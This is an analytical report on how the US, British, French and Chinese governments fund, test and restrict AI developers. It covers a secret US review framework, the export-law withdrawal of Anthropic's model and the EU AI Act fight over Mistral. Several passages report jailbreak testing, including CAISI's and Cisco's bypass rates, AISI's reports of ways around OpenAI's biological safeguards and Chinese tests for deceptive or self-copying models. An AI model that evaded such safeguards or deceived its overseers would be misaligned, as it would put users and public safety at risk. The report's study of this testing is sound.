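The administration finished its framework for these reviews around August 1 and has kept it secret. CBS News reported that it was still unpublished on September 10 (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued on September 1 for the text, the names of the participating companies and the legal basis (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*).

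The government agreed in September to a narrower request but then refused to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. On October 30 it withheld all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the index of those records, which include the seven-page framework and 28 messages, dated June 25 to September 17, telling labs which partners may have early access to a covered model. The government was therefore regularly approving early users by the fall.

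The index also suggests that the legal basis is thin. When Protect Democracy asked for records on the framework's legal authority, the government pointed to one document, a draft executive order from May.

Some of this secrecy is reasonable. If the NSA published its hacking tests, a developer could train a model to fail them on purpose, and a hostile government would learn which abilities worry US officials. But publishing the rules for how long a review lasts, or how a company can dispute its result, would not help an attacker. Conner lists some basic questions that remain open, including which models the framework covers and whether a participating lab may still share them with other governments. Without answers, a smaller developer cannot plan for a review.

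Secrecy also makes favoritism hard to detect. The Center for American Progress imagines officials accepting the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and rejecting the Democratic National Committee. There is no sign that this has happened, but the public would have no way to find out if it had.

### Who can appeal?

A lab that disagrees with the government has few places to go:

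| | Executive order, June 2 | Letter to Anthropic, June 12 | Request to OpenAI, June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | The president's general authority | Export law | None published |
| Binding on the company | No | Yes | No |
| Effect | Up to 30 days of government access | Two models offline, most users for 19 days | Limited release for about 12 days |
| Appeal | The order creates no enforceable rights | Mainly within the Commerce Department | No formal decision to challenge |

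Decisions under export law are unusually hard to challenge. Congress exempted most decisions under the 2018 act from the law that lets courts overturn arbitrary agency actions, although a company can still argue that a decision violates the Constitution. Under the department's rules, appeals go to the under secretary in charge of the bureau. That was Kessler, who would have had to overrule a letter from his boss, Lutnick.

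By contrast, Anthropic could challenge its supply-chain designations in court, and it won in California. A government that wants to restrain a lab without much interference from judges will probably find export controls more convenient.

### Did both labs get the same treatment?

By June, Anthropic had been fighting the Pentagon in court for three months. OpenAI had a contract for classified work and had offered the government shares, an offer that became public days after the delay. Anthropic lost its models completely under a legal order, while OpenAI received a request and kept some customers. The difference in treatment looks like favoritism, and the Transformer commentary suggests that officials may have been using the law to hurt a company they disliked.

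The strongest evidence for this suspicion is Anthropic's finding that older models could do the same things as Fable. The government left GPT-5.5 on sale, but GPT-5.5 did not have Mythos-like abilities behind its safeguards, so the two cases were not quite equal.

Timing explains some of the remaining difference between the two cases. Fable was already public when officials learned of the bypass, so only a withdrawal could stop people from using it, whereas OpenAI had come to them before its launch. The results were also more alike than the methods. Officials allowed Anthropic to give Mythos to selected partners on June 26, the same day OpenAI began its limited release, and both companies were free to sell to everyone within two weeks. The government's decision to delay OpenAI as well suggests that punishing Anthropic was not its only aim.

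Hostility may still have led officials to act sooner and put off discussion. A serious bypass in a model that OpenAI or xAI had already released would be a better test. If the department again sent an order within days, Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon would seem much less important.

### One department with several jobs

Kessler told Congress that his bureau relies on CAISI to assess the risks of models. Both belong to the Commerce Department, which Lutnick oversees. The department also manages the government's Intel stock and licenses the chip sales to China from which the government takes a share.

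Having testers and enforcers in one department has advantages. If CAISI finds that a model will help anyone attack a power station, its staff can alert colleagues who have the power to stop it. A tester without such colleagues can only report the finding, with no assurance that anyone will act on it.

But the department acted with little outside scrutiny. The State, Defense and Energy departments also review export license applications, but Kessler said that a letter like the one to Anthropic does not need their approval and that they did not review it. After The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House, Kessler insisted that the decision was based on the government's own evaluation of the risk and not on a phone call.

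Anthropic reports that CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong." Neither the department nor Anthropic has said when CAISI tested the old safeguards. It is therefore unclear whether CAISI held this view before June 12, in which case Lutnick overruled his own experts, or reached it only later, in which case he acted before the tests were finished.

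The arrangement could also make labs less open. If an engineer discovers a prompt that bypasses the safeguards on her company's model, telling CAISI would help the government and perhaps other labs, but it would also inform the department that can take the model off the market within days. Labs will share such findings most freely if officials promise that reporting them quickly counts in a company's favor, and no such promise is public.

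The Intel shares matter less here, because withdrawing an AI model for three weeks has little effect on a chipmaker's value. A stake in one AI lab would create a much greater conflict of interest. Some Fable users presumably switched to ChatGPT while Fable was offline, so if the Commerce Department had owned 5 percent of OpenAI at the time, it would have profited from its own order against a competitor.

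The June order also contrasted with the department's other work. As of July, the department had not added any entity to its export blacklist since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008. During those months, it used export controls more visibly on an American lab than on the foreign companies the blacklist is meant for.

### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain also tests models from companies it wants as partners and investors. Its AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. In 2025 the department signed partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI to use their products in public services and attract investment. A harsh report on a partner's model could therefore embarrass the minister responsible for the institute. The government also has its £500 million fund for domestic AI start-ups.

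The main difference is that Britain gave the institute no authority to block a model, and a separate department handles export licenses. A lab therefore risks little by showing the institute a weakness, which may encourage it to share more. The institute's researchers had access to unreleased versions of OpenAI's safeguards and sent the company more than a dozen reports of ways around its protections against biological misuse. But if OpenAI had ignored those reports, the institute could have done little except publish its concerns.

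### Did the models become safer?

Government pressure clearly changed Fable. Anthropic trained the new classifier because of the dispute, and officials worked with the company on the details. How much this improved safety depends on whether the Amazon technique was dangerous, and the only detailed public evidence comes from Anthropic, which had a strong interest in calling the technique harmless. The promise of earlier access to future models could matter more, since officials might find the next bypass before launch instead of three days after.

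The events of June 2026 support the case for partnership less than the earlier cooperation does. That cooperation produced the NNSA classifier and the repairs to ChatGPT Agent without any public threat. The power to withdraw Fable came from export law rather than a contract or shareholding, so the government could have used it against a lab with which it had no relationship. A dated copy of CAISI's report on Fable would help show whether CAISI's testing influenced that decision.

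## France's support for Mistral and the EU AI Act

Mistral AI, a Paris company founded in April 2023, is Europe's best-known developer of general-purpose AI models. The French state owns part of it through a public bank, buys its products and publicly promotes it. In November 2023, France joined Germany and Italy in trying to keep binding rules for such models out of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. Critics concluded that the governments were protecting their national champions at the expense of safety.

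### A small stake and large orders

France holds its stake in Mistral through Bpifrance, a public investment bank whose shareholders are the French state and the Caisse des Dépôts, a public financial group (Bpifrance, 2026). BusinessGhana's *What is Mistral AI* lists Bpifrance among at least thirteen investors in Mistral's first funding round, when the company was a month old. Bpifrance invested again in 2025 and 2026. Its stake is probably small, but Mistral's latest announcement does not give the size.

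| Date | Raised | Valuation | Lead investor |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | $112 million | $260 million | Lightspeed (US) |
| December 2023 | €385 million | $2 billion | Andreessen Horowitz (US) |
| September 2025 | €1.7 billion | €11.7 billion | ASML (Netherlands) |
| September 2026 | €3 billion | over €21 billion | Samsung (South Korea) |

ASML, which makes the machines that print advanced chips, paid €1.3 billion in 2025 for about 11 percent of Mistral and became its main shareholder, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Mistral AI raises €1.7bil as ASML becomes its top shareholder* (2025). ASML's finance chief also joined Mistral's strategic committee (Capital Brief's *ASML becomes biggest Mistral shareholder with €1.3B investment*). The 2026 round created new shares worth about 14 percent of the company. ASML took part, so it probably owns somewhat more than the roughly 9.5 percent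 it would have held if it had bought none of them.

Mistral AI's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* lists other public investors in the 2026 round. Belfius, a bank owned by the Belgian state, already held shares, while the state of Luxembourg and the Scaleup Europe Fund were new investors. The European Commission, which launched that fund with private investors, also enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. This gives it a conflict of interest like the US Commerce Department's with Intel, though a milder one because a private firm, EQT, manages the fund.

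Public orders probably help Mistral more than Bpifrance's shares do. In May 2026 the Caisse des Dépôts group agreed to start with nearly 40,000 licenses for Mistral's tools and expand to as many as 100,000 users. Nineteen of its entities joined the purchase, including Bpifrance, which is both a shareholder and a customer. The group's chief executive, Olivier Sichel, said that supporting French technology companies had become an essential mission and that public purchasing should be part of it (Caisse des Dépôts (2026)). The government's digital directorate tested Mistral's models in its own products under an agreement with the title *Convention de délégation de gestion* (Ministère de l'économie (2025)), and universities began a trial in 2026. President Emmanuel Macron has also urged television viewers to download Mistral's chatbot instead of ChatGPT.

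France has done all this mainly because it fears dependence. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, testified under oath to a parliamentary inquiry on May 12, 2026, that a country using AI in essential services must be sure nobody can cut it off (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 42*, 2026). A US government order against Anthropic strengthened his argument a month later, when it left French customers without two of the company's models.

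The stake gives the state little formal control. Arnaud Caudoux, Bpifrance's deputy chief executive, told the same inquiry that the bank, as a minority investor, can warn a company that it is becoming too dependent on one cloud provider, for example, but cannot forbid it to sign the contract (Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 30* (2026)). He also said that Bpifrance audits the cybersecurity of the companies it finances. It could similarly check an AI developer for dangerous models, and a warning from a shareholder that is also a customer would have some influence.

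### Mistral leaves military limits to the state

Mistral signed a first agreement with the defense ministry's AI agency, AMIAD, in March 2025. A three-year framework agreement followed in December, according to Army Recognition's *France deploys Mistral AI across military to accelerate operational decision-making*. The framework agreement, which AMIAD oversees, lets the armed forces and affiliated bodies, including the Atomic Energy Commission, use Mistral's models (The Star's *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement* (2026)). AMIAD and Mistral also research robotics and AI that runs inside other equipment, according to Mistral AI's *Through AMIAD, the French Ministry of Defense is advancing research with Mistral* (2026).

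A member of the inquiry asked Mensch about his ethical limits in light of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. He replied that Mistral, unlike some other companies, does not claim a say over how the army uses its products. He said the company must explain how reliable its tools are, but the army has a democratic legitimacy that a company lacks. He also said that France needs AI in autonomous systems to deter enemies such as Russia, which uses AI heavily in drones.

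This is close to the "any lawful use" terms that the Pentagon demanded. If Mistral's engineers warned that a model was unreliable, the army could use it anyway. There is no public sign that France had to pressure Mistral to accept this, and its founders may agree with the policy. But a company that depends on the state for money, orders and publicity would find it hard to refuse.

### What Mistral and Aleph Alpha wanted in 2023

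The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021. Its draft regulated uses of AI and set strict duties for risky ones, such as sorting job applicants. After ChatGPT appeared, the European Parliament added duties for developers of foundation models, then a common name for general-purpose models. By fall 2023, negotiators were working on a tiered system with stricter duties for more powerful models.

Mistral wanted the law to go back to regulating uses of AI. That November, Mensch argued publicly that if the law made products safe, the companies building them would demand safe and controllable models, and developers would compete to supply them. Jonas Andrulis, the founder of the German developer Aleph Alpha, made a similar case.

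Cédric O was Mistral's link to the government. He had advised Macron on the digital economy and then served as digital minister until May 2022. He became a co-founder and shareholder of Mistral in April 2023 and advised it on public affairs until February 2024, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 45* (2026). He also helped organize a June 2023 open letter in which more than 150 executives from companies such as Airbus and Siemens criticized the European Parliament's draft of the AI Act.

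In May 2026, the inquiry's rapporteur, Cyrielle Chatelain, suggested to O that his position had changed between his time in government and his work for Mistral. He swore that it had not moved "one iota," and said the rules he objected to appeared only in September 2023, after he had left office. The Parliament had in fact adopted its rules for foundation models in June 2023. Even if O's position never changed, he could still have had an unfair advantage, because few people who disagreed with him had recently worked for the president.

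O compared AI to a hammer, telling the inquiry that the law does not regulate hammers but forbids hitting people with them. He thought it made no sense to regulate a model by the computing power used to train it, regardless of whether it is used to study clouds for the weather service or to design products for children. He also said Mistral could afford the paperwork but small start-ups could not.

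The hammer comparison does not fit how companies build AI products. Suppose a hundred small firms use the same model, and a simple trick makes it explain how to produce a nerve agent. If the law regulates only uses, each firm has to find the flaw itself, and most lack the experts to do so. The developer could find the flaw and fix it for all of them. The weather example is also misleading, since a model that only predicts the weather is not general-purpose and the rules would not cover it. O's point about start-ups is better, but it supports exempting small models rather than all models.

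### The joint paper and the final law

France, Germany and Italy argued in a joint paper in November 2023 that the risks lie in how people apply AI, not in the technology (Digital Watch's *Germany, France, and Italy reach consensus on AI Act with mandatory self-regulation*). They proposed "mandatory self-regulation" through a code of conduct instead of legal duties. Developers would publish technical data sheets describing their models, the models' intended uses and the results of bias studies, according to Agence Europe's *France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules on foundation models*. The code would bind the companies that signed it, with no sanctions at first (The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation*).

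Negotiators agreed on the final law on December 8, and it rejected most of this:

| | Joint paper, November 2023 | Final AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Code of conduct for companies that sign | Binding on every developer selling in the EU |
| Information | Published data sheets | Technical documents, a copyright policy and a public summary of training data |
| Most powerful models | No separate legal duties | Safety tests, risk reduction, cybersecurity and reports of serious incidents |
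| Penalties | None at first | Up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The Act presumes that a model belongs in the most powerful group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of models above this threshold must notify the Commission, but they can release the model without waiting for its approval. O incorrectly told the inquiry that they must ask for authorization.

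The number of calculations needed to train a model is roughly six times its parameters (the numbers it learns) times its tokens (the pieces of text it learns from). Mistral's first model had 7 billion parameters. If Mistral trained it on 10 trillion tokens, it used about 4 × 10²³ calculations, or 4 percent of the threshold. A model with 100 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens would exceed the threshold, at 1.2 × 10²⁵. The threshold would therefore have covered a few American models from 2023 but not Mistral's, although Mistral clearly meant to build larger ones.

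The three governments got some of what they wanted. Developers who release their models' weights under an open license, as Mistral often does, are exempt from some of the paperwork unless the model is above the threshold. The law also kept codes, but as a way to comply with legal duties rather than a substitute for them. For models below the threshold, the final law is weaker than the Parliament wanted, since it had sought risk assessment for all foundation models. But the dispute probably changed the law only modestly, because negotiators were already moving toward tiers before the joint paper and other software companies also lobbied for open models.

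### The campaign for delay

In July 2025 Mensch and dozens of other European executives signed a letter asking the Commission to pause the Act's rules on general-purpose models and high-risk uses for two years. ASML's chief executive also signed, two months before his company invested in Mistral. The Commission refused, and the first duties for general-purpose models took effect that August as planned. The Commission has been able to fine developers for breaking them since August 2026.

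In November 2025, Macron and the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, called for a one-year delay to the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses, which were due to take effect in August 2026. The next day the Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring and education, and August 2028 for AI inside products such as medical devices. By May 2026, French lawmakers were treating the delay as settled.

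O opposed it. He now runs a company that sells AI learning tools to parents, and he told the inquiry that strict rules are right when companies give children AI, even though those rules are bad for his business. His testimony makes it harder to dismiss his 2023 objections as a general dislike of regulation.

The delay helps Mistral less than it helps the companies that use its models. A bank that scores loan applicants with AI gets more time to document its system, while Mistral's duties as a developer stay the same. Mistral still benefits indirectly, because customers may buy sooner if they have fewer rules to meet. France Travail, the national employment agency, is already a customer, and employment is one of the Act's high-risk areas.

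Mensch still complains about overlapping European rules on AI, privacy and copyright, and says they frighten entrepreneurs into moving to the United States. He said that five of Mistral's about 1,000 employees work on compliance. If each costs €150,000 a year, the total is €750,000, less than 0.1 percent of the €1 billion that Mistral planned to spend on research in 2026. Such a burden would be much heavier for a start-up of ten people, but a company that small would be unlikely to train a model anywhere near the Act's threshold.

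### Mistral's safety record

Mistral agreed in July 2025 to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, weeks after asking for the pause. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Aleph Alpha also signed, while Meta refused. For models above the threshold, the code requires developers to write a plan for managing severe risks and a safety report on each model. Developers send these reports to the Commission and only sometimes have to publish a summary, so outsiders cannot tell how well Mistral follows the code.

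Mistral was slower than some similar companies to explain its approach to severe risks. In May 2024 it joined fifteen other developers in promising to publish a safety framework by February 2025. Mistral missed the deadline, while Naver of South Korea and Cohere, a Canadian start-up that also sells mainly to businesses, met it. Cohere's framework deals more with security and everyday harms than with catastrophes, so the difference in actual safety may be small. But Mistral had the money to write a framework, and it produced a detailed study of its models' environmental impact, which it says was the first by any AI company.

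Enkrypt AI, a company that sells safety testing, reported in May 2025 that two Mistral models were more likely than leading OpenAI and Anthropic models to give harmful answers about chemical weapons and the sexual abuse of children. The gap was very large, although Enkrypt profits from finding such problems and a comparison with companies of Mistral's size would have been fairer.

Mensch's testimony about hacking is more worrying. He accused an American competitor of "marketing based on fear" over Anthropic's Mythos and said that Mistral's models could find all the vulnerabilities credited to Mythos. Independent tests would show whether he is right. If he is, Mistral should be very careful about releasing such models with open weights, because it cannot take back a model that people have downloaded. If he exaggerated, he gave lawmakers a false picture of what French AI can do.

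None of this shows that state support made Mistral careless. Meta and xAI, which don't have French state support, have also received harsh criticism for their safety work. But France could have required Mistral to publish a safety framework as a condition of its orders, and there is no public sign that it did.

### Did France weaken the law for Mistral?

The timing and the people involved support this view. Mistral did not exist when the Commission proposed the Act. Seven months after Mistral started, it had a former minister as its adviser, and France was asking for almost exactly what the company wanted. *AI Act at risk* (2023), a commentary by the law firm Taylor Wessing, describes the governments' change of position as a "U-turn" made under pressure from their domestic AI companies.

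Bpifrance's financial interest was too small to explain France's defense of Mistral. Even if the bank had owned 5 percent of the company in December 2023, its shares would have been worth about $100 million, a trivial sum for the French state. France had a stronger political motive, since Macron wanted proof that Europe could build its own AI. It would probably have defended Mistral just as firmly if Bpifrance had owned no shares.

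A second explanation is that the governments feared for European industry in general. This explains why Italy signed the joint paper although it had no developer comparable to Mistral or Aleph Alpha. It also fits the later delay, which mainly helps companies that use AI. According to the Reuters report on which The Decoder based its article, the three governments wanted the code to apply to small European developers as well as large American ones, because exempting the small developers could make customers trust them less. A government that cared only about its national champion would have accepted that exemption.

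However, this explanation doesn't fit the demand to drop developers' duties very well. Most European companies buy models rather than build them. A hospital software firm is better off if the law makes OpenAI test its model and share the results than if the firm has to do all the work itself. Dropping the duties would have helped Mistral and Aleph Alpha but hurt many of their customers.

The third possibility is that large American companies lobbied for the same result. They had the most to gain because theirs were the models near the threshold. OpenAI had earlier lobbied the EU not to treat general-purpose systems as high-risk by default. Mensch told the inquiry that American companies have far more lobbyists in Brussels and that "they are the ones who win." In February 2024, soon after the EU's governments approved the final text, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which invested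 €15 million. Some members of the European Parliament felt Mistral had served as a front for American interests.

The evidence doesn't fully support that accusation. The €15 million investment was less than 1 percent of Mistral's value, and Mistral had its own reasons to oppose the rules. But American venture capital firms had led both of Mistral's 2023 funding rounds, so France was also defending their investment. American lobbying may well have made the governments more receptive, though no public evidence shows that it led to the joint paper.

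Support for national champions best explains why France and Germany singled out foundation models, while wider worries about industry help explain why Italy joined them and why the high-risk rules later came under attack. The champions got less than they asked for because the Parliament and other governments could outvote France and Germany or bargain with them. A law written by France alone might have looked quite different. Germany gained especially little, since Aleph Alpha stopped competing to build leading models in 2024, before any of the duties it had opposed took effect.

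## Chinese state investment and control of AI companies

The Chinese state owns shares in many of the country's AI developers, but most of its power over them comes from law. A company must register a chatbot with the authorities before offering it to the public, no matter who owns its shares. People in Washington often cite this mixture of state money and control as the reason American labs must not slow down.

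### National funds and city funds

The largest pool of state money is for chips. The China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, known as the Big Fund, raised 344 billion yuan (about $50 billion) for its third phase in 2024, mainly from the finance ministry and state banks. In January 2025 it helped set up a separate national AI fund of 60 billion yuan (about $9 billion).

Provinces, cities and state-owned companies run many more funds. In June 2026, nine city-owned companies and one district in Beijing started a 22-billion-yuan fund that is not specifically for AI (投中网, *LP周报丨220亿，今年最大地方国资基金落子北京*, 2026). *How Beijing became China's biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips* (Chen, 2026) reported that state-affiliated investors supplied more than 90 percent of the capital promised to China's private-equity market in 2025, up from just under 79 percent in 2021. The 2025 figure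 overstates the state's role in AI, because large private companies such as Tencent pay for their models out of their own profits.

Zhipu, a Beijing developer founded by a team from Tsinghua University, shows how cities compete for AI companies. It had raised over 16 billion yuan from state funds and technology companies by early 2025, according to DIGITIMES. Caixin Global (2025) reported that two Hangzhou state investors joined a funding round of more than 1 billion yuan that March, alongside investors from Zhuhai and Chengdu, and that Beijing's AI fund invested in April. Shanghai's state funds then added $140 million. A city usually wants offices, jobs and tax revenue in return, which gives its officials good reason to want the company to grow quickly but little reason to ask how its models behave.

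Zhipu no longer depends on this money. It listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, and in September it raised HK$39.3 billion by selling shares and convertible bonds, according to 财新网's *智谱融资393亿港元 7月以来第二次募资* (2026). That is about thirty times the March 2025 round. But it has kept its ties to local government, and in October it set up a venture fund with Hangzhou state investors (证券时报's *智谱、杭州国资等成立智能创投合伙企业*).

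### Five percent of DeepSeek, almost without votes

DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company whose R1 model drew worldwide attention in early 2025, had no outside investors until June 2026. It grew out of a hedge fund owned by its founder, Liang Wenfeng. Liang put about 20 billion yuan of his own money into DeepSeek's first funding round, which some people had expected the Big Fund to lead (Jiang, 2026, *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry*).

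Liang also made the outside investors pay into a partnership that he manages. They have a claim on DeepSeek's value but no voting rights, and they cannot sell for five years. The one exception was the national AI fund, which paid about 1 billion yuan for shares in the company itself, with voting rights and no ban on selling, according to 陈 (2026), in *DeepSeek完成500亿元创纪录融资，交易架构设计特殊*.

State investors supplied 2 percent of DeepSeek's first funding round and 27 percent of its second, which raised 105.5 billion yuan (about $16 billion) in October (智东西, *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光*, 2026). China Mobile, China Telecom and CITIC Securities took part. According to 郑's *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* (2026), the new investors' partnership owns 17.265 percent of DeepSeek. The state's part of that stake and the national AI fund's shares therefore give it a claim on about 5 percent of the company.

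The national AI fund invested another 1 billion yuan in the second round and probably received voting rights again. Tencent's 10 billion yuan bought 9.5653 percent of the partnership, so the partnership must have taken in about 104.5 billion yuan, 1 billion less than DeepSeek raised. This difference matches the national fund's investment, which suggests that the fund invested outside the partnership. But the fund would own only about 0.4 percent of DeepSeek, and Liang keeps control.

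State investment gave officials little bargaining power over DeepSeek. *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地* (杨, 2026) reports that investors who asked for better terms were mostly told there was no room to negotiate, and that they received little information about the company. One state investor stayed out because its rules did not allow it to invest through the deal's structure. Without a vote or much information, investors cannot insist on safety tests. The state can still influence DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, because the company needs government permission to operate.

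### How 1 percent can carry a veto

In April 2021 a state-backed company paid about 2 million yuan for 1 percent of the main Chinese unit of ByteDance, which owns TikTok and its Chinese sister app, Douyin. The buyer, partly owned by a fund linked to the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, appointed one of the unit's three directors. In 2023 another company backed by that fund took 1 percent of a unit of the online retailer Alibaba.

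A small state stake can be powerful because Chinese company law lets shareholders write special rights into a company's charter. On a board of three, the other two directors can normally outvote the state's director. But if the charter requires all the directors to agree before the company changes its business plan, the state's director can block the change alone. The charter could also give that director authority over particular matters. The Financial Times reported in 2023 that the state's director at a ByteDance unit had a say over strategy, mergers and senior executives' pay, and could appoint its chief censor.

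The state buys shares in the unit that holds the licenses for Chinese websites and apps. Foreign investors usually own shares in a separate overseas parent company, which controls the unit through contracts. The state therefore does not have to spend the billions of dollars that 1 percent of ByteDance as a whole would cost. ByteDance says the state's stake has no effect on its business outside China.

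Officials could already suspend an app without owning any of it. The golden share also gives the state early information, because its director can object to a new product months before regulators see it. In principle, a director could demand tests of whether an AI model helps users make biological weapons. But the reported powers concern what people read and watch, and no state director is publicly known to have used them to prevent AI accidents.

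### Registration and testing

Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI to the Chinese public have had to follow special rules. If a service could influence public opinion, the company must also complete a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). By March 2025, regulators had registered 346 services.

A 2024 technical standard sets out the tests, and a national standard based on it took effect in November 2025. Under the 2024 version, a company needs at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks. It must meet three targets:

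| Test | Required result |
|---|---|
| Sample of 1,000 questions from the full set | At least 90 percent acceptable answers |
| Questions the model should refuse | At least 95 percent refused |
| Harmless questions | No more than 5 percent refused |

The first group of risks concerns "socialist core values" and includes content that could undermine the government, along with terrorism and pornography. The other groups include discrimination, breaches of privacy and theft of trade secrets. The 2024 document also told developers to pay attention to longer-term dangers, such as models that deceive people, copy themselves or help make biological weapons, but it set no test for these dangers.

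Most of this is content control rather than protection against catastrophic accidents. A model can become very good at avoiding questions about the 1989 Tiananmen protests without anyone measuring how much it could help a chemist make a nerve agent. The passing scores are also better suited to offensive remarks than to weapons, because a model that answers one dangerous question in twenty would pass. Someone who asked such a model fourteen independent questions would have about an even chance of getting at least one answer.

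The rules also leave out models that a company uses only for research or internally. A developer would not have to register a model trained to break into computer networks if it never offered the model to the public. Yet the system prepares China to regulate frontier risks, because companies already have testing teams and officials can already keep a product off the market. Adding a few hundred questions about pathogens would be much easier than creating such a system from nothing.

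Since September 2025, services have also had to label AI-generated text, images, audio and video, both visibly and in the file's metadata. Labels can help prevent fraud, such as scams that imitate a relative's voice. They do little against criminals who use their own software, and they may make it easier for the authorities to trace critics.

### Limits on travel and foreign chips

The state also tries to keep its technology from the United States. In early 2025, the press reported that officials had advised leading AI executives not to travel there and that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports. Keeping researchers in China prevents them from taking American jobs or revealing training methods at conferences abroad. It also prevents them from comparing safety tests with foreign colleagues, which makes it harder for either country to learn from the other's mistakes.

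For the same strategic reason, officials press companies to use Chinese chips and have held back imports of Nvidia's licensed H200. This pressure has slowed Chinese labs. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had delayed a new model after failing to train it on Huawei chips, which the authorities had encouraged it to use. It went back to Nvidia chips for training. The Chinese government was evidently willing to accept a later release to reduce its dependence on a rival.

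### How carefully Chinese developers test for severe risks

Chinese developers have published less about catastrophic risks than the leading American labs, and their models have been easier to misuse. The table shows three outside assessments from 2025. The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, graded companies' safety practices. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, measured how often models complied with openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to bypass safeguards. The network company Cisco ran a similar test with 50 harmful prompts.

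| Assessment | Chinese developers | American developers |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, December | Zhipu D, DeepSeek D, Alibaba D− | Anthropic C+, OpenAI C+, Google C, xAI D, Meta D |
| CAISI, September: harmful requests answered | DeepSeek 94% | US comparison models 8% |
| Cisco, January: successful attacks | DeepSeek R1 100% | Meta's Llama 3.1 96%, GPT-4o 86%, o1-preview 26% |

CAISI belongs to a department that restricts chip sales to China and promotes American AI, so it has a reason to make DeepSeek look bad. But the gap is too large to dismiss as bias, and Cisco found the same weakness. DeepSeek acknowledged in a 2025 paper in *Nature* that people can get past R1's safeguards, and said that the filters on its service make the model much safer. Anyone who downloads the model can run it without those filters.

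Nationality explains only part of the difference. Two American companies, xAI and Meta, got the same grade as Zhipu and DeepSeek, and Meta's Llama did almost as badly as DeepSeek's R1 on Cisco's test. Meta and DeepSeek both released their models' weights, which makes it possible for users to remove the safeguards. A developer that expects this may see less reason to perfect them.

Like Mistral, Zhipu broke its promise to publish a safety framework by February 2025, and it still had not published one when the Future of Life Institute issued its December grades. Seventeen companies, including DeepSeek, have signed separate commitments that a Chinese industry alliance issued in December 2024. They promised to attack their own models to find flaws and to be open about what they do, but the alliance cannot punish companies that break these promises.

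The best public evidence of frontier testing in China comes from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute. In July 2025 the laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a framework for managing severe risks. The laboratory then tested Chinese and American models in seven areas, including hacking, biological weapons, deception and self-copying. It found that none had crossed a red line, which would have meant stopping development or deployment, but it could not rule out that most had reached a lower warning level for biological and chemical risks.

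These tests show that Chinese researchers and at least some officials take catastrophic risks seriously. In April 2025 President Xi Jinping called for systems to give early warning of AI risks and respond to emergencies, and in September a government framework covered loss of control. But so far officials have enforced rules on content much more strictly than anything in these documents. A law requiring companies to report the laboratory's tests for each new model would be stronger evidence of a change in priorities.

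### Military customers

The Chinese state does not need shares in a company to get its help, and its military buys AI from many private companies. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology examined 2,857 notices of AI-related military contracts from 2023 and 2024. Of the 338 organizations that won at least two contracts, about three-quarters were newer suppliers without declared state ownership.

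DeepSeek's models are popular with military buyers partly because they are free to download. Reuters reported in October 2025 that about a dozen army procurement notices from that year mentioned them. Norinco, a state-owned arms maker, had also presented a military vehicle that it said could use DeepSeek to carry out combat-support missions. The notices show only that army units wanted such systems, and Norinco's vehicle may not work as advertised.

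DeepSeek's license for its V3 model, released in December 2024, banned military use "in any way." A month later, the company released R1 under the MIT license, a standard open-source license that allows almost any use. The change removed a safeguard against military and surveillance use, but there is no evidence that the Chinese army asked for it. Developers like the MIT license because it is short and familiar. The old ban was also hard to enforce, since DeepSeek cannot see what people do with a downloaded model. Chinese military researchers had already adapted one of Meta's Llama models, even though its license also banned military use.

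A Chinese company that wanted to refuse military or surveillance work would have little legal protection. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organizations to support state intelligence work, and the courts answer to the Communist Party. No leading Chinese developer is known to have publicly refused to work for the army, though outsiders would probably never hear about a private refusal.

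The Chinese government has accepted some limits on its military use of AI. It published a position paper in 2021 calling for human control of military AI, and in November 2024 Xi Jinping and President Biden agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Neither the paper nor the agreement lets outsiders check what the army does or restricts the use of AI to watch Chinese citizens.

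### Does Chinese state backing leave American labs no room for caution?

Supporters of a faster US policy argue that Beijing will pay for whatever its labs need, so any American delay will give China the lead. Pete Hegseth's Pentagon strategy treated speed as decisive for similar reasons. Companies make this argument too. In March 2025, OpenAI called DeepSeek "state-subsidized" and "state-controlled" in a submission asking the White House for relief from US state AI laws.

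Calling DeepSeek "state-subsidized" was at best a guess at the time, because the state did not buy shares until fifteen months later. State investors put about 29.5 billion yuan ($4.4 billion) into DeepSeek's two rounds, which is still modest by American standards and roughly what OpenAI takes in each month. 杨 reported that investors wanted more of the second round than was available and that DeepSeek turned some away, so the company could probably have raised nearly as much from private investors without the state.

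The Chinese state also supports AI companies in ways other than buying shares. Some local governments offer cheap electricity to data centers that use Chinese chips, and DeepSeek is reportedly building a large data center in Inner Mongolia, according to Global Times' *DeepSeek plans to raise $15b in new funding round* (2026). The state's share of new investment rose very quickly between June and October. American officials could reasonably expect more state support in future, particularly if Chinese chips improve.

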